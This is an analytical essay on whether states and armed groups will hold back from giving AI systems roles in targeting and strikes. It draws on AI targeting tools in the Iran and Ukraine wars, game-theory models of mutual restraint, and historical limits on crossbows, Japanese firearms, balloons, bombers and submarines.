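# Whether militaries and armed groups will refrain from arming AI systems: the evidence from earlier weapons

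## What it means to arm an AI system

Arming an AI system means giving it a part in finding, choosing or striking targets. In 2017 the Pentagon began using computer vision to search drone footage for militants' hideouts, and by 2026 militaries were using AI in two large wars. US commanders used it to draw up target lists for the air campaign against Iran. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) describes both sides in Ukraine flying drones that use AI to recognise targets, navigate and steer themselves to impact. Governments have discussed limits since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, but the talks have not produced a treaty on AI weapons. The November 2026 session ended with only a plan to keep talking, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more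 talks* (ABC News, 2026).

The question is whether states and armed groups (insurgents, terrorists, militias, criminal cartels) that are able to put AI into weapons will refrain from doing so. Answering it requires a forecast of conduct. Whether such weapons are lawful, or whether the world would be better without them, are separate questions, and their answers can differ from the forecast. Armies used poison gas in the First World War in breach of treaties. Japan all but stopped making firearms for some 250 years from the early 1600s, although its rulers never outlawed them. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) describes both cases in a survey of attempted limits on weapons since antiquity. It counts a limit as a success only where it changed what states did, and concludes that a limit's legal status had almost nothing to do with whether it held. Similarly,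 the declared intentions of a general or a software company matter to a forecast only so far as they predict what the speaker, or whoever controls the weapon next, will do.

Some argue that useful technologies almost always become weapons. Others reply that norms, treaties, fear of retaliation and public resistance have blocked some weapons and can block some uses of AI. Part of this disagreement arises because "arming" can mean anything from giving soldiers software that lists targets on a screen to deploying a drone that finds and attacks targets on its own.

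### Three degrees of arming

The mildest degree is target advice, in which software proposes targets and people decide whether to attack and carry out any strike. The US military's Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, works this way. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, explains that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into one picture. It then lists targets by type (missile batteries, radar stations, senior commanders), ranks them, and suggests which unit should strike and with what weapon. An officer approves or rejects the suggestion. The White House says US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, over 340 a day.

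Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that humans would always make the final decisions. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, quotes him and also reports that an army corps using Maven needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. That reduction explains both the system's appeal and the unease about it. Nilza Amaral, a researcher at the London policy institute Chatham House, worries that human approval could become a formality as officers come to rely on whatever the system produces.

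With guidance, a person picks the target and the AI steers the weapon to it, often after the radio link has gone. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that circles and then dives on its target, worked this way. An operator flew the drone for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive, when the onboard guidance could pursue the chosen target without a data link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Militaries want this because jamming can cut the link. NDTV's *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies* reports that many newer systems in the Ukraine war can stay locked on a target under electronic attack. The idea is not new. The Pentagon calls such weapons "semi-autonomous", a class that also includes the familiar fire-and-forget missile, according to the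 Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

A further step is target selection, in which the weapon picks what to strike within limits that people set beforehand. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to do this since the early 1990s. It finds and destroys enemy radars without anyone having to point out a particular one. Such a weapon is autonomous, meaning that once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. The term still applies if an operator is watching and could call off the attack, because the attack goes ahead unless someone stops it.

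It is less certain whether anyone has used AI target selection against people. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a Ukrainian drone developer's account of a 2024 test in which ten drones cut their links and killed Russian soldiers. Kyiv has not confirmed the account. Ukrainian investigators say that AI chose the final target of a Russian drone that killed three civilians on 6 July 2026, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026).

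The boundaries between the degrees are unclear. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. A person chose the group, so under the Pentagon's definitions this looks like a semi-autonomous attack. But the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that may or may not have belonged to the formation, it is hard to say that a human chose those targets. Software that recommends targets raises a similar problem. *Defining Autonomy*, by two analysts at the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which assigns targets and decides when to strike should itself count as the autonomous weapon, regardless of what carries out the strike. On that definition, Maven's successors would become autonomous weapons as soon as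 they no longer needed an officer's approval, even if the bombs and drones stayed the same.

Whether militaries will refrain can therefore have a different answer for each degree. For target advice, the question is mostly settled. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (March 2026) concluded that AI-supported targeting was becoming the norm. A military gives up little by adopting it, since it needs no new weapon and keeps formal control. AI guidance also seems to be becoming the norm wherever jamming is heavy. The question is still open for target selection. McAuliffe writes that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, though she finds it plausible that hundreds or thousands of them will be there within a few years. If the degrees are treated as one, people can cite Maven as proof that restraint has failed and the absence of drone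 swarms as proof that it works.

### What there is to refrain from

Restraint means not developing, holding or using a weapon that one could have. An actor can refrain from research, possession, any use, or use against certain targets, and past agreements have differed in which of these they restrict. According to Scharre and Lamberth, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty tries to keep states from acquiring the underlying technology. The landmine and cluster-munition treaties forbid making or keeping the weapons but do not restrict the knowledge of how to make them. Early twentieth-century rules allowed bombers and submarines but tried to restrict how states used them and against whom. Selective restraint need not have a moral motive. Nazi Germany murdered people with gas on an enormous scale but never used it against a power that could retaliate in kind.

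A state can take different positions on researching, possessing and using the same AI weapon, and on what it may target. The United States comes close to doing so. Its policy does not prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons, the Congressional Research Service notes, and officials have said that competitors might compel the country to build them. They have not said whether it already has. Just Security interprets the current rules as not authorising the fielding of any offensive autonomous weapon, and knows of no report that one has been fielded, but it points to projects that could lead to one, including an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis. Research is therefore under way, possession is unclear, and use appears to be on hold. A military might also restrict targets, for example by letting a weapon choose among radars but never among people.

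### How weapons spread, and the rules against it

Diffusion is the spread of a military technology or practice from its first users to others. Firearms, for example, reached Japan in the mid-1500s, around the time armies elsewhere were adopting them, and in 1592 tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried them into Korea. Proliferation is the diffusion of a weapon that other states are trying to keep from spreading, such as nuclear weapons.

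A state that goes without a weapon because its rivals cut off the parts has not shown restraint and should not be counted as if it had. Most AI weaponry is spreading and nobody can stop it, but the advanced chips behind some of it are closer to the nuclear case. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. In 2020 the United States cut it off from advanced chips made in Taiwan by restricting the use of the American equipment that made them.

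Actors who hold back by choice may be following a norm, a treaty or a unilateral policy. A norm is a shared expectation about what is acceptable, whether or not it is written into law. The oldest norm about weapons is probably the aversion to poison. The Laws of Manu, an ancient Hindu code, prohibited warriors from fighting with poisoned arms. Scharre and Lamberth think such prohibitions eased the way for modern bans on chemical and biological weapons, although nobody knows how well ancient armies obeyed them. A treaty is an explicit agreement among states. It may provide for verification, which is how the parties check that the others are complying.

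A unilateral policy binds only the party that adopts it, and that party can drop it. Japan's retreat from the gun was unilateral, and no other country had promised anything in return. The government required all gunsmiths to move to one city in 1607, put them on salary in 1609 whether or not they made guns, and placed very few orders. In 1853 American warships sailed into Tokyo Bay past coastal cannon more than two centuries old, and Japan soon rearmed.

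The main American rule on autonomous weapons is also unilateral. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires a review by senior officials, which the deputy secretary can waive for urgent military need. A June 2026 presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes a letter in which Senator Ruben Gallego warned that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians. Congress has required the Pentagon to notify it of changes to the directive, which makes it harder, though still possible, to rewrite the directive unnoticed.

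Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. Taken literally, this rule would ban much of the guidance that Ukrainian drones already use, so in practice it presumably applies to the choice of target.

### Why AI is unlike most earlier weapons

AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. So do chemistry and the internal combustion engine, yet states still managed to define gas shells and submarines and to argue about limits on them. Scharre and Lamberth observe that states could not have given up industry altogether. Any soldier could follow a rule of "no gas", but "no AI" would resemble a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Dual use therefore rules out a sweeping ban and makes the ingredients of weapons hard to withhold, but it leaves room for limits on particular weapons.

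Because AI is largely software, a bomb that can choose its own target may look exactly like one that cannot. Inspectors could ask to read the code, but after they left, a state could load a different version across its whole fleet far faster than it could build missiles. One way round this is to restrict features that outsiders can see, for instance by prohibiting all small armed drones, whether or not they can choose their own targets. States would then have to give up much more than the feature people object to. Militaries have a similar problem with their own rules. Small Wars Journal points out that procurement and regulation assume a machine will stay roughly as it was when bought, but an update a week later can change what it can do.

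So either a person or a program can run the same weapon. The American company Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks among themselves, which by some measures makes them autonomous weapons. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator had to make the final decision on each strike, so in practice, according to Just Security, the company's customers use them as semi-autonomous weapons. Similarly, a soldier operates the machine guns described in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* by remote control, but the guns can also track targets with AI.

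A forecaster learns little from knowing who owns machines like these, because restraint depends on a setting and on the orders about who may change it. Outsiders may learn of a change late or never. The 2024 test in Ukraine became public about two years later, and the case against Russia over the July 2026 deaths rests on wreckage that the other side in the war examined. Some breaches will surely go unrecorded, so any estimate of restraint is likely to be too high.

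Private companies build much of this software, so they too can refuse to take part. Palantir makes Maven, which from late 2024 also ran on Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Klare reports that the US government then barred Anthropic from military work and brought in OpenAI and others to replace it. The CSIS analysts want the government to own the software that directs drones, partly so that a chief executive's decision can't interfere.

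### Which precedents to compare

No earlier weapon had all of these features, so it makes sense to compare several that had some. Scharre and Lamberth see the closest parallel in the decades around 1900, when states tried to regulate aircraft, submarines and gas while the technology was still changing. The limits on bombing and submarine warfare collapsed. The pre-emptive ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed to before anyone had used the weapon widely in war, has held so far. Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, landmines and cluster munitions have mixed records, with long stretches of restraint and some serious breaches.

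Older examples are weaker evidence. Sceptics often cite the crossbow, which was in widespread use within decades of the second medieval papal decree banning it. Optimists could cite Japan's restraint with guns, but that depended on a single government controlling every gunsmith in the country.

A list of only attempted bans would also mislead, because states usually compete in military technology without limits. Including states' armed drones helps correct for that. Armed groups need a separate case, since treaties between governments are little guide to how groups that sign nothing will behave. The remaining three cases concern AI itself: the weapons now in use in Ukraine and elsewhere, the companies that refused military work, and the treaty talks. These bear most directly on the forecast, but they are very recent, and restraint that is two or three years old has had little time to fail.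 Nine cases chosen this way can't be used to estimate how often restraint succeeds, but they can show which conditions were present when it lasted and which were missing when it broke down.

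## Why militaries adopt new weapons, and why they sometimes do not

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, the American naval officer Alfred Mahan remarked that people had always objected to new weapons as barbarous, but that the weapons had eventually come into use anyway. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts 2015) opens its long survey of attempted limits with this remark. In a 1928 book on aerial bombing, M. W. Royse similarly argued that states restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". The Hague delegates had kept explosive shells, mines and torpedoes, but had given up expanding bullets, which Royse thought inefficient, and bombing from free balloons, which he thought useless. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015) quotes Royse and finds that later practice partly supports his claim.

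The American law professors Anderson and Waxman expect autonomous weapons to follow the same path. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), they call the advance of automation in weapons "frankly inevitable". They argue that companies are automating cars and financial trading, so much of the technology will exist whether or not an army pays for it. They call this the supply side in an earlier essay for the Hoover Institution. On the demand side, combat is becoming too fast for human reactions, and voters want governments to protect both their own soldiers and nearby civilians. Warships already carry defences that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a crew could not decide on each one in time.

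Militaries can easily arm unarmed systems because they do it in small steps. An army that has bought an unarmed scouting robot can fit a gun to the next model. At first the robot alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. A later version fires unless the operator vetoes the shot, and a still later one asks permission only when it expects civilian harm above a set level. Then an enemy jams the radio link, and the obvious remedy is to let the robot operate without one. This last step has since happened in Ukraine, much as Anderson and Waxman described it. No single step looks like a decision to build a killer robot, which also makes it hard for negotiators to say what a treaty should forbid.

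Rivalry also pushes militaries to adopt new weapons. When a weapon gives one side a great advantage, others tend to copy it. Anderson and Waxman doubt that other states would have held back if the United States had, since those states were developing the same technology. Anderson and Waxman also worry that careless states might build machines that simply shoot back at whatever is shooting, with no regard for civilians, because these are much easier to build than machines that comply with the laws of war. A scrupulous army facing such machines would want faster defences, and therefore more autonomy in its own weapons. A ban would appeal to governments with no plans for these weapons but do little to restrain those most likely to build them.

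But the change Anderson and Waxman thought inevitable was more automation, much of which stops short of selecting targets. They expected genuine autonomy to stay rare for the foreseeable future and wanted legal limits on it. They also conceded that the ban on poison gas had worked well through most of the twentieth century.

*Banning Autonomous Weapons* disputes the argument that autonomous weapons are inevitable. It says people tend to conclude from this argument that lawyers should find some justification for the weapons, because governments will otherwise dismiss the law as an obstacle to security. Using the forecast this way can help make it come true, because it gives people who might have objected a reason not to.

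Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, replied on the blog Duck of Minerva that a country's ability to build a weapon does not determine whether it will. States outlawed expanding bullets in 1899, when only colonial armies had used them, and later outlawed blinding lasers, although several countries had spent money on them. One reader objected that autonomous weapons offer far greater tactical value than either. That is a fair criticism of the examples, but a single useful weapon that states chose not to deploy is enough to show that adoption is not strictly inevitable. A forecaster also needs to know how often states forgo useful weapons and under what conditions.

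In Duck of Minerva's *Resistance is Not Futile* (2013), Carpenter had already answered the related claim that weapon bans never work. Carpenter points out that no multilateral treaty ever banned submarines or military aircraft outright, though sceptics like to cite both. The post also cites a study by James Morrow, which found that states obeyed the rules on chemical and biological weapons better than any other laws of war he examined, including those protecting civilians and prisoners. The rules on aerial bombing ranked second, which is surprising given the Second World War and suggests that such rankings depend heavily on how one scores compliance.

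### Two rivals: a worked example

An invented example helps show why rivals arm and what might stop them. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to arm an AI system. The payoffs are only illustrative, and higher is better.

| | B refrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A arms** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by arming whether B refrains (4 rather than 3) or arms (2 rather than 1). Game theorists call this a dominant strategy. B faces the same choice, so both arm and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had refrained.

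Rivals usually meet more than once, though. Suppose they face this choice repeatedly, and each values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1. Suppose also that in each round when one state breaches, the other catches it with probability q. If it does, it arms for good, and both get 2 in every round from then on.

A state that breaches once gains 1 point immediately (4 instead of 3). With probability q, it then loses 1 point (2 instead of 3) in every later round. In present terms that endless loss is worth δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). Restraint holds if the expected loss is at least as big as the gain:

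q × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which rearranges to δ ≥ 1/(1 + q).

If the states always catch breaches, q is 1 and a weight of 0.5 on the future is enough. If they catch a quarter of them, the weight has to be at least 0.8. At one in twenty it has to be above 0.95, and if nobody ever catches a breach, no weight below 1 will do. (A state that goes on cheating until its rival notices faces the same threshold.)

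Both q and δ are probably low for AI weapons. *Arms Control and Lethal Autonomy*, from CNA, a research organisation that works for the US government, points out that using lethal autonomy is a software action and leaves no trace unless the weapon keeps a record. This makes q low. CNA recommends building in a recorder that logs whether a person or the machine decided to attack, but this would reassure an enemy only if the owner handed over the data and the enemy believed it. δ is likely low because a government that fears losing a war this year has little reason to care about later rounds.

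Now suppose that a state that arms alone gets 2.5 instead of 4. Perhaps the weapon works badly, an older one does the job nearly as well, or allies and voters object strongly to its use. If its rival refrains, a state now does better by refraining too (3 rather than 2.5), so mutual restraint is stable even in a single round, with no threat of punishment.

Mutual arming is also stable, because a state that expects its rival to arm gets 2 by arming and only 1 by refraining. Which outcome the two states reach depends on how much they trust each other. If A thinks B will refrain with probability p, A gets an average of 1 + 2p by refraining and 2 + 0.5p by arming, so A should refrain only if p is at least two-thirds. Inspections would still be useful in this version of the game, but mainly to reassure each state that the other is refraining, since neither wants to cheat.

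States have sometimes behaved as if they were playing the repeated game. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers found with it. Scharre and Lamberth, who describe this case, think that militaries at war hold back because they fear reprisals, and that international disapproval does little to restrain them.

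### Money, skills and organisation

Some militaries hold off because they can't manage the change, not because of norms or fear of retaliation. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much money it takes and how far a military has to reorganise itself. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of money and reorganisation, so very few navies have mastered them. Nuclear weapons require enormous sums but less reorganisation. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, yet Horowitz found that long-established groups with settled methods were less likely to adopt it than newer ones.

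AI guidance relies heavily on commercial parts and software, so lack of money will stop few states from adopting it. Reorganising the army may be harder than finding the money. When a system like Maven takes over most of the targeting work, an army has to reassign the staff who did it and train officers to judge when the software is wrong. Some staff will resist, as people in any large organisation do when their jobs are about to disappear.

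From the outside, this kind of delay looks like restraint, but it can end quickly once someone sells a finished product that needs little training. Anderson and Waxman expected less sophisticated armies, and perhaps armed groups, to buy automated weapons as these became ordinary goods. A forecaster who finds that most militaries have not fielded a weapon should therefore ask how many could have.

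### What makes a weapon easier to limit

Three surveys of past limits try to identify which weapons states will give up. Watts names six relevant qualities of the weapon itself: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety. Crootof lists eight traits that go with successful bans, some of which concern the treaty or the politics around it. Scharre and Lamberth build on both and sort the factors into desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value relative to its perceived horribleness. Feasibility is whether states could make a limit work if they wanted one.

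| | Watts | Crootof | Scharre and Lamberth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Probably the most important factor; states rarely give up effective weapons | Bans usually fail if the weapon is very effective and nothing else can do its job | The most important part of desirability |
| Type of harm | Limits are easier if field hospitals can't readily treat the wounds | Claims of needless suffering or indiscriminate harm help little by themselves | Part of a weapon's horribleness |
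| Threat to the existing order | Limits nearly always fail | Not listed | A reason for states to want limits |
| Newness and deployment | New weapons have a mixed record; widely deployed ones are hard to ban | Not listed separately | Early bans are easier in some ways, but nobody yet knows the weapon's value |
| Earlier rules | Not listed | Help, unless technology has made the weapon more useful | Help |
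| Public campaigns | Can succeed even against effective, widely deployed weapons | Help, but are far from decisive | Not a separate factor |
| Wording | Not listed | Clear and narrow | Clear and simple |
| Checking compliance | Not listed | Easier if the wording is clear | Some means of observing rivals is essential |
| Which states take part | Not listed | Many, including those that make or use the weapon | The fewer needed, the better |

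All three agree about military value but explain it differently. Watts distinguishes a weapon's power to win wars from its power to reach enemies that other weapons can't. Fire can reach soldiers inside a bunker, which helps explain why incendiary weapons are still lawful against troops despite long campaigns to ban them. Crootof puts more weight on whether a substitute exists. Armies could give up lasers that blind permanently because they kept lasers that dazzle temporarily, so she considers that ban a poor precedent for autonomous weapons, some of which do things no other weapon can.

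Watts disagrees with Scharre and Lamberth about weapons that upset the balance of power. Watts takes disruptiveness as a strong sign that a limit will fail. Submarines, for instance, threatened British naval supremacy, and repeated attempts to ban them failed. Scharre and Lamberth see disruptiveness as a motive for control and point to the American and Soviet missile treaties, which held at least for a time. Both views can be right, because a leading power wants to ban whatever threatens its lead, and weaker powers want the weapon for the same reason. A limit has a better chance when everyone who would have to accept it fears the disruption, as the two superpowers did.

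A second disagreement concerns rules that allow a weapon but restrict its use. Watts finds that once a weapon is in service, states accept such rules more readily than a ban. In Scharre and Lamberth's survey, these rules broke down in wartime, while simple, complete bans mostly held. The findings differ partly because Watts studies what states will agree to, while Scharre and Lamberth study what they do afterwards, which matters more for forecasting conduct. Governments may therefore be more willing to sign restrictions on the use of AI weapons than a ban, but also more likely to break them.

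CNA looked at six past agreements on weapons such as landmines and chemical arms, and found that the United States, Russia and China made the same choice each time, joining five and staying out of the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Six agreements is a small sample, but the pattern is consistent with great powers giving up a weapon together or not at all. North Korea joined none of the six, so even a ban that satisfied the great powers would probably leave some states outside it.

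The lists suggest that autonomous weapons will be hard to ban. Crootof thought in 2015 that only one of her eight traits, an active civil-society campaign, favoured a ban. Navies in several countries already relied on Aegis, a ship-defence system that she counts as autonomous, and there had been no great public outcry. She also thought a treaty would struggle to define autonomy, because a high threshold would miss the weapons that states are building and a low one would keep those states from signing. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, concluded that states were unlikely to agree to a meaningful ban in the near future, mainly because nobody was sure how effective the weapons would be. Scharre and Lamberth are more hopeful, but only about limits on particular uses.

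Watts also argues that militaries readily accept a new weapon when it has a familiar predecessor, as the missile does in the catapult shot. This works against restraint on autonomous weapons, because some officers already regard them as a more sophisticated kind of fire-and-forget missile.

These lists are useful for knowing what to look for in a case, but they can't yet be used to calculate the odds that a ban will succeed. Crootof drew eight factors from about ten kinds of weapon, and with so many factors and so few cases, it's possible to explain almost any outcome after the event. Her last factor, commitment by states, is close to a claim that bans succeed when states want them to. She does not try to weigh the factors against each other, and she admits that every successful ban had its own mixture of hard work and luck.

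### Crossbows and Japanese guns

Pope Urban II banned the use of the crossbow against Christians in 1097, and Innocent II repeated the ban in 1139 in a decree that also covered ordinary archers. Rulers ignored the bans, and the crossbow was the standard archery weapon in France for several centuries, until firearms gradually replaced it. It isn't certain why the popes objected. Scharre and Lamberth think it was because a peasant with a little training could now kill an armoured knight, and Watts also interprets the ban as an attempt to protect mounted nobles. Another theory is that people found it inhuman to kill from so far away, but Scharre and Lamberth point out that ordinary bows had a longer range.

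The crossbow ban lacked almost everything that might have helped it. The weapon worked very well, many rulers would have had to give it up, and the penalty was religious. The decrees also left rulers free to shoot at non-Christians, so they had good reason to keep their crossbows and crossbowmen. The episode shows that moral condemnation alone did not stop a useful weapon. We can learn very little from it about rivals who can watch each other and retaliate.

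The Tokugawa government, which took power in Japan in 1603, kept buying firearms, but only a few dozen large ones in one year and 250 to 300 small ones in the next, for a warrior class of about half a million. Some gunsmiths turned to making swords. Culture may have played a part. The sword was central to how samurai saw themselves, and samurai made up 7 to 10 per cent of the population, while the warrior class in European countries made up less than 1 per cent.

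Scharre and Lamberth think politics mattered more, and their comparison with England is persuasive. In 1523 Henry VIII barred anyone earning less than £100 a year from owning a gun. Twenty years later he went to war with France and authorised guns for every male aged 16 or over. Japan had weak neighbours, no serious foreign threat until 1853, and only one brief rebellion, in 1637. In terms of the worked example, there was no second player, and the government would have gained almost nothing by arming.

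Their account relies on Noel Perrin's book *Giving Up the Gun*. Later historians, including David Howell, have shown that Japanese farmers kept many guns to drive animals away from their crops. Japan gave up the gun only as a weapon of war, at a time when it had no wars to fight. States now arming AI systems have rivals doing the same, so England in 1543 is the closer parallel.

### What the record leaves out

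Lists of famous cases probably make restraint look rarer than it is. Failed bans make memorable stories, but a weapon that an official rejected at the design stage may be recorded only in a file. Anderson and Waxman mention that Pentagon lawyers rejected blinding lasers in the 1990s and, reportedly, some cyberweapons more recently. Hardly anyone counts such decisions, and nobody knows how many there have been.

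In a 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, listed technologies that people had pursued slowly or not at all despite apparently large rewards, including human cloning and geoengineering. Her list is good evidence against the idea that people build whatever they can. But most of the technologies on it are civilian, and forgoing human cloning does not make a country more vulnerable to attack. She included some weapons but wondered whether they were just not very useful.

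That doubt applies to much of the record. One of the CCW's protocols forbids weapons whose fragments don't show up on X-rays, and states have easily complied with it. A reader who commented on Carpenter's post at Duck of Minerva argued that no country could have made such a weapon. If so, their compliance is not evidence of restraint, and counting the protocol as a success makes bans in general look more effective than they are. The missing files bias the record in the opposite direction, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

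Even a well-known case such as the neutron bomb, a small nuclear weapon designed to kill with radiation more than with blast, can be hard to classify. Scharre and Lamberth give it as an example of tacit restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union, but the restraint was only partial. President Carter postponed production in 1978 after protests in Europe, and President Reagan went ahead in 1981, though the finished warheads stayed in the United States. Protest, Soviet reactions and doubts about the bomb's usefulness could each explain why the United States did not deploy it in Europe, and these explanations are hard to separate.

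A related weakness of Royse's rule is that it can never be proved wrong if people decide how useful a weapon was only after seeing whether armies abandoned it. Royse counted expanding bullets among the inefficient weapons that states were happy to give up, while Carpenter counts them as clearly useful weapons that states gave up anyway, and police forces still use them. A fairer test is to look at what militaries thought of a weapon, and spent on it, while they were still free to choose. By that test, poison gas looks more useful than undetectable fragments. The main powers of the Second World War each stockpiled thousands of tons of gas, which they would hardly have done if they had thought it worthless.

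## Limits on bombing and submarine warfare, 1899 to 1945

Air forces and navies spent heavily on bombers and submarines in the first half of the twentieth century, and governments never agreed to give up either. Several times, though, governments tried to limit which targets aircraft could bomb and what a submarine had to do before sinking a merchant ship. Both sets of limits had collapsed by the end of 1941.

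### The balloon ban and Britain's change of mind

The first limit came at The Hague in 1899, when states promised not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons, or by similar new methods, for five years. They could still own balloons, and the promise applied only in wars between states that had made it. Delegates disliked how inaccurate balloons were, but they limited the promise to five years because they expected steerable, more accurate ones soon.

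France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia ratified the 1899 ban, according to the party list in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*. Britain did not sign it. Sarah Percy and Neil Renic note in *International Affairs* (2025) that Lord Wolseley encouraged the British forces that year to explore dropping bombs from balloons, because better weapons could make up for a small army.

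By the second Hague conference in 1907 the ban had lapsed and the great powers had largely reversed their positions on it. Germany now led in airships and France in aeroplanes, and Britain had begun to fear that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. Lord Reay, a British delegate, argued that the earth and sea gave armed forces enough room and that the air should be left free. Keefer (2016), in *The Second Hague Peace Conference*, shows that the Foreign Office deliberately used humanitarian arguments to hide its strategic motives. He adds that, fortunately for Reay, no one noticed that Britain was the only great power that had not joined the first ban. Hansard (1907) records that two days before the debate the war secretary had declined to increase that year's grant for research on flight, although he knew what other countries were doing. One year's budget is weak evidence, but a government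 that is behind in a weapon and does not plan to catch up has an obvious interest in banning it.

Thirty states voted to renew the 1899 ban on dropping explosives from balloons, five voted against, including France and Russia, and nine abstained, according to a news cable in Papers Past's *Peace Conference*. Germany voted in favor on condition that everyone agreed, so with France opposed, its vote did not commit it to the ban. Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify the renewal. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not, and lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907* attributes the great powers' caution to the progress of flight since 1899. The United States fits this pattern less well, since it had also signed the first ban.

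The renewed ban was to last until a third peace conference, which never met, so it is formally still in force. It has had almost no practical effect. It did not bind a party at war with a country outside the agreement, and it lapsed if such a country joined a war between parties, so it would not apply in any general war in Europe.

The 1907 conference also extended an existing rule against bombarding undefended towns to cover attack "by whatever means", including from the air. Most great powers accepted this, but no rule prohibited indiscriminate bombardment of civilians in a defended town, as the Peace Palace Library's *Air Warfare and International Law* points out. In November 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire, an Italian pilot carried out the first successful bombing from an aeroplane, in Libya. Italy had not ratified either agreement.

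### Rules for bombers

In the First World War, Germany made 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain, killing about 1,400 people. The raids achieved little militarily, but they left British air officers with an exaggerated idea of what bombing could do to morale. Hugh Trenchard, head of the Royal Air Force, said the "moral effect" of bombing was 20 times the material effect. Scharre and Lamberth found no evidence for the figure. Britain nevertheless built its air force around long-range bombers, so states were trying to restrict a weapon that some of them expected to win wars.

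The most careful attempt to limit bombing was a set of rules that jurists from six countries drafted at The Hague between December 1922 and February 1923. The rules allowed aircraft to bomb only military objectives and prohibited bombing to terrorise civilians. Away from the front, a crew could not attack a military target if doing so meant bombing civilians indiscriminately. Near the front, a crew could attack if there was good reason to think the target important enough to justify the danger to civilians. The rules therefore required crews to judge how near the fighting was, how much the target mattered and where the bombs would probably land, at a time when bombs often landed far from their targets.

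No state ratified the rules. A British air minister told Parliament that the powers concerned could not agree on them (Hansard, 1930). An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1934) still called them the best thinking available, but noted that they did not define aerial bombardment.

At the League of Nations disarmament conference of 1932–34, the United States proposed abolishing all bombing aircraft. The conference rejected the proposal, partly because some delegates feared that civil aircraft would undermine a ban. AI raises the same dual-use problem in a more severe form. Britain, which again felt vulnerable to air attack, led efforts to prohibit bombing. Yet British and French aircraft had been bombing people in Iraq, Syria and other places whose inhabitants could not bomb Britain or France in return.

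### How restraint broke down in 1940

When war began in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the governments involved to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, as long as their opponents also refrained. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw heavily, arguing that the 1907 rule protected only undefended cities and that Warsaw had defences. Poland could do little in response and made only one air attack on Germany, against a factory.

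Germany was much more careful with Britain, which could retaliate. Hitler initially forbade air attacks even on British warships unless the British attacked first. Britain attacked German ships but held back from strategic bombing on land. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,000 civilians in Rotterdam, and Allied newspapers reported 30,000 dead. Britain then began bombing oil, rail and industrial targets in at least 13 German cities. Germany replied with small raids, but Hitler still ordered them to hit only military targets and reserved for himself any decision to bomb civilians in reprisal.

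On the night of 24 August 1940, several German bombers lost their way and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin, Hitler publicly promised to eradicate British cities, and the Blitz followed. The Royal Air Force later estimated that more than 20 German cities were at least 40 per cent destroyed. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that each government thought it was responding to the other, and that neither decided all-out bombing was in its interest.

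The worked example in the previous section assumed that a state never mistakes an accident for a breach. Suppose instead that each night of raids carries a 2 per cent chance (an invented figure) of a stray attack that looks deliberate, and that one such attack is enough to end restraint. The chance of restraint lasting 100 nights is then 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 per cent. Better detection would not have helped much, since Britain could tell that bombs had fallen on London but not that the crews had lost their way.

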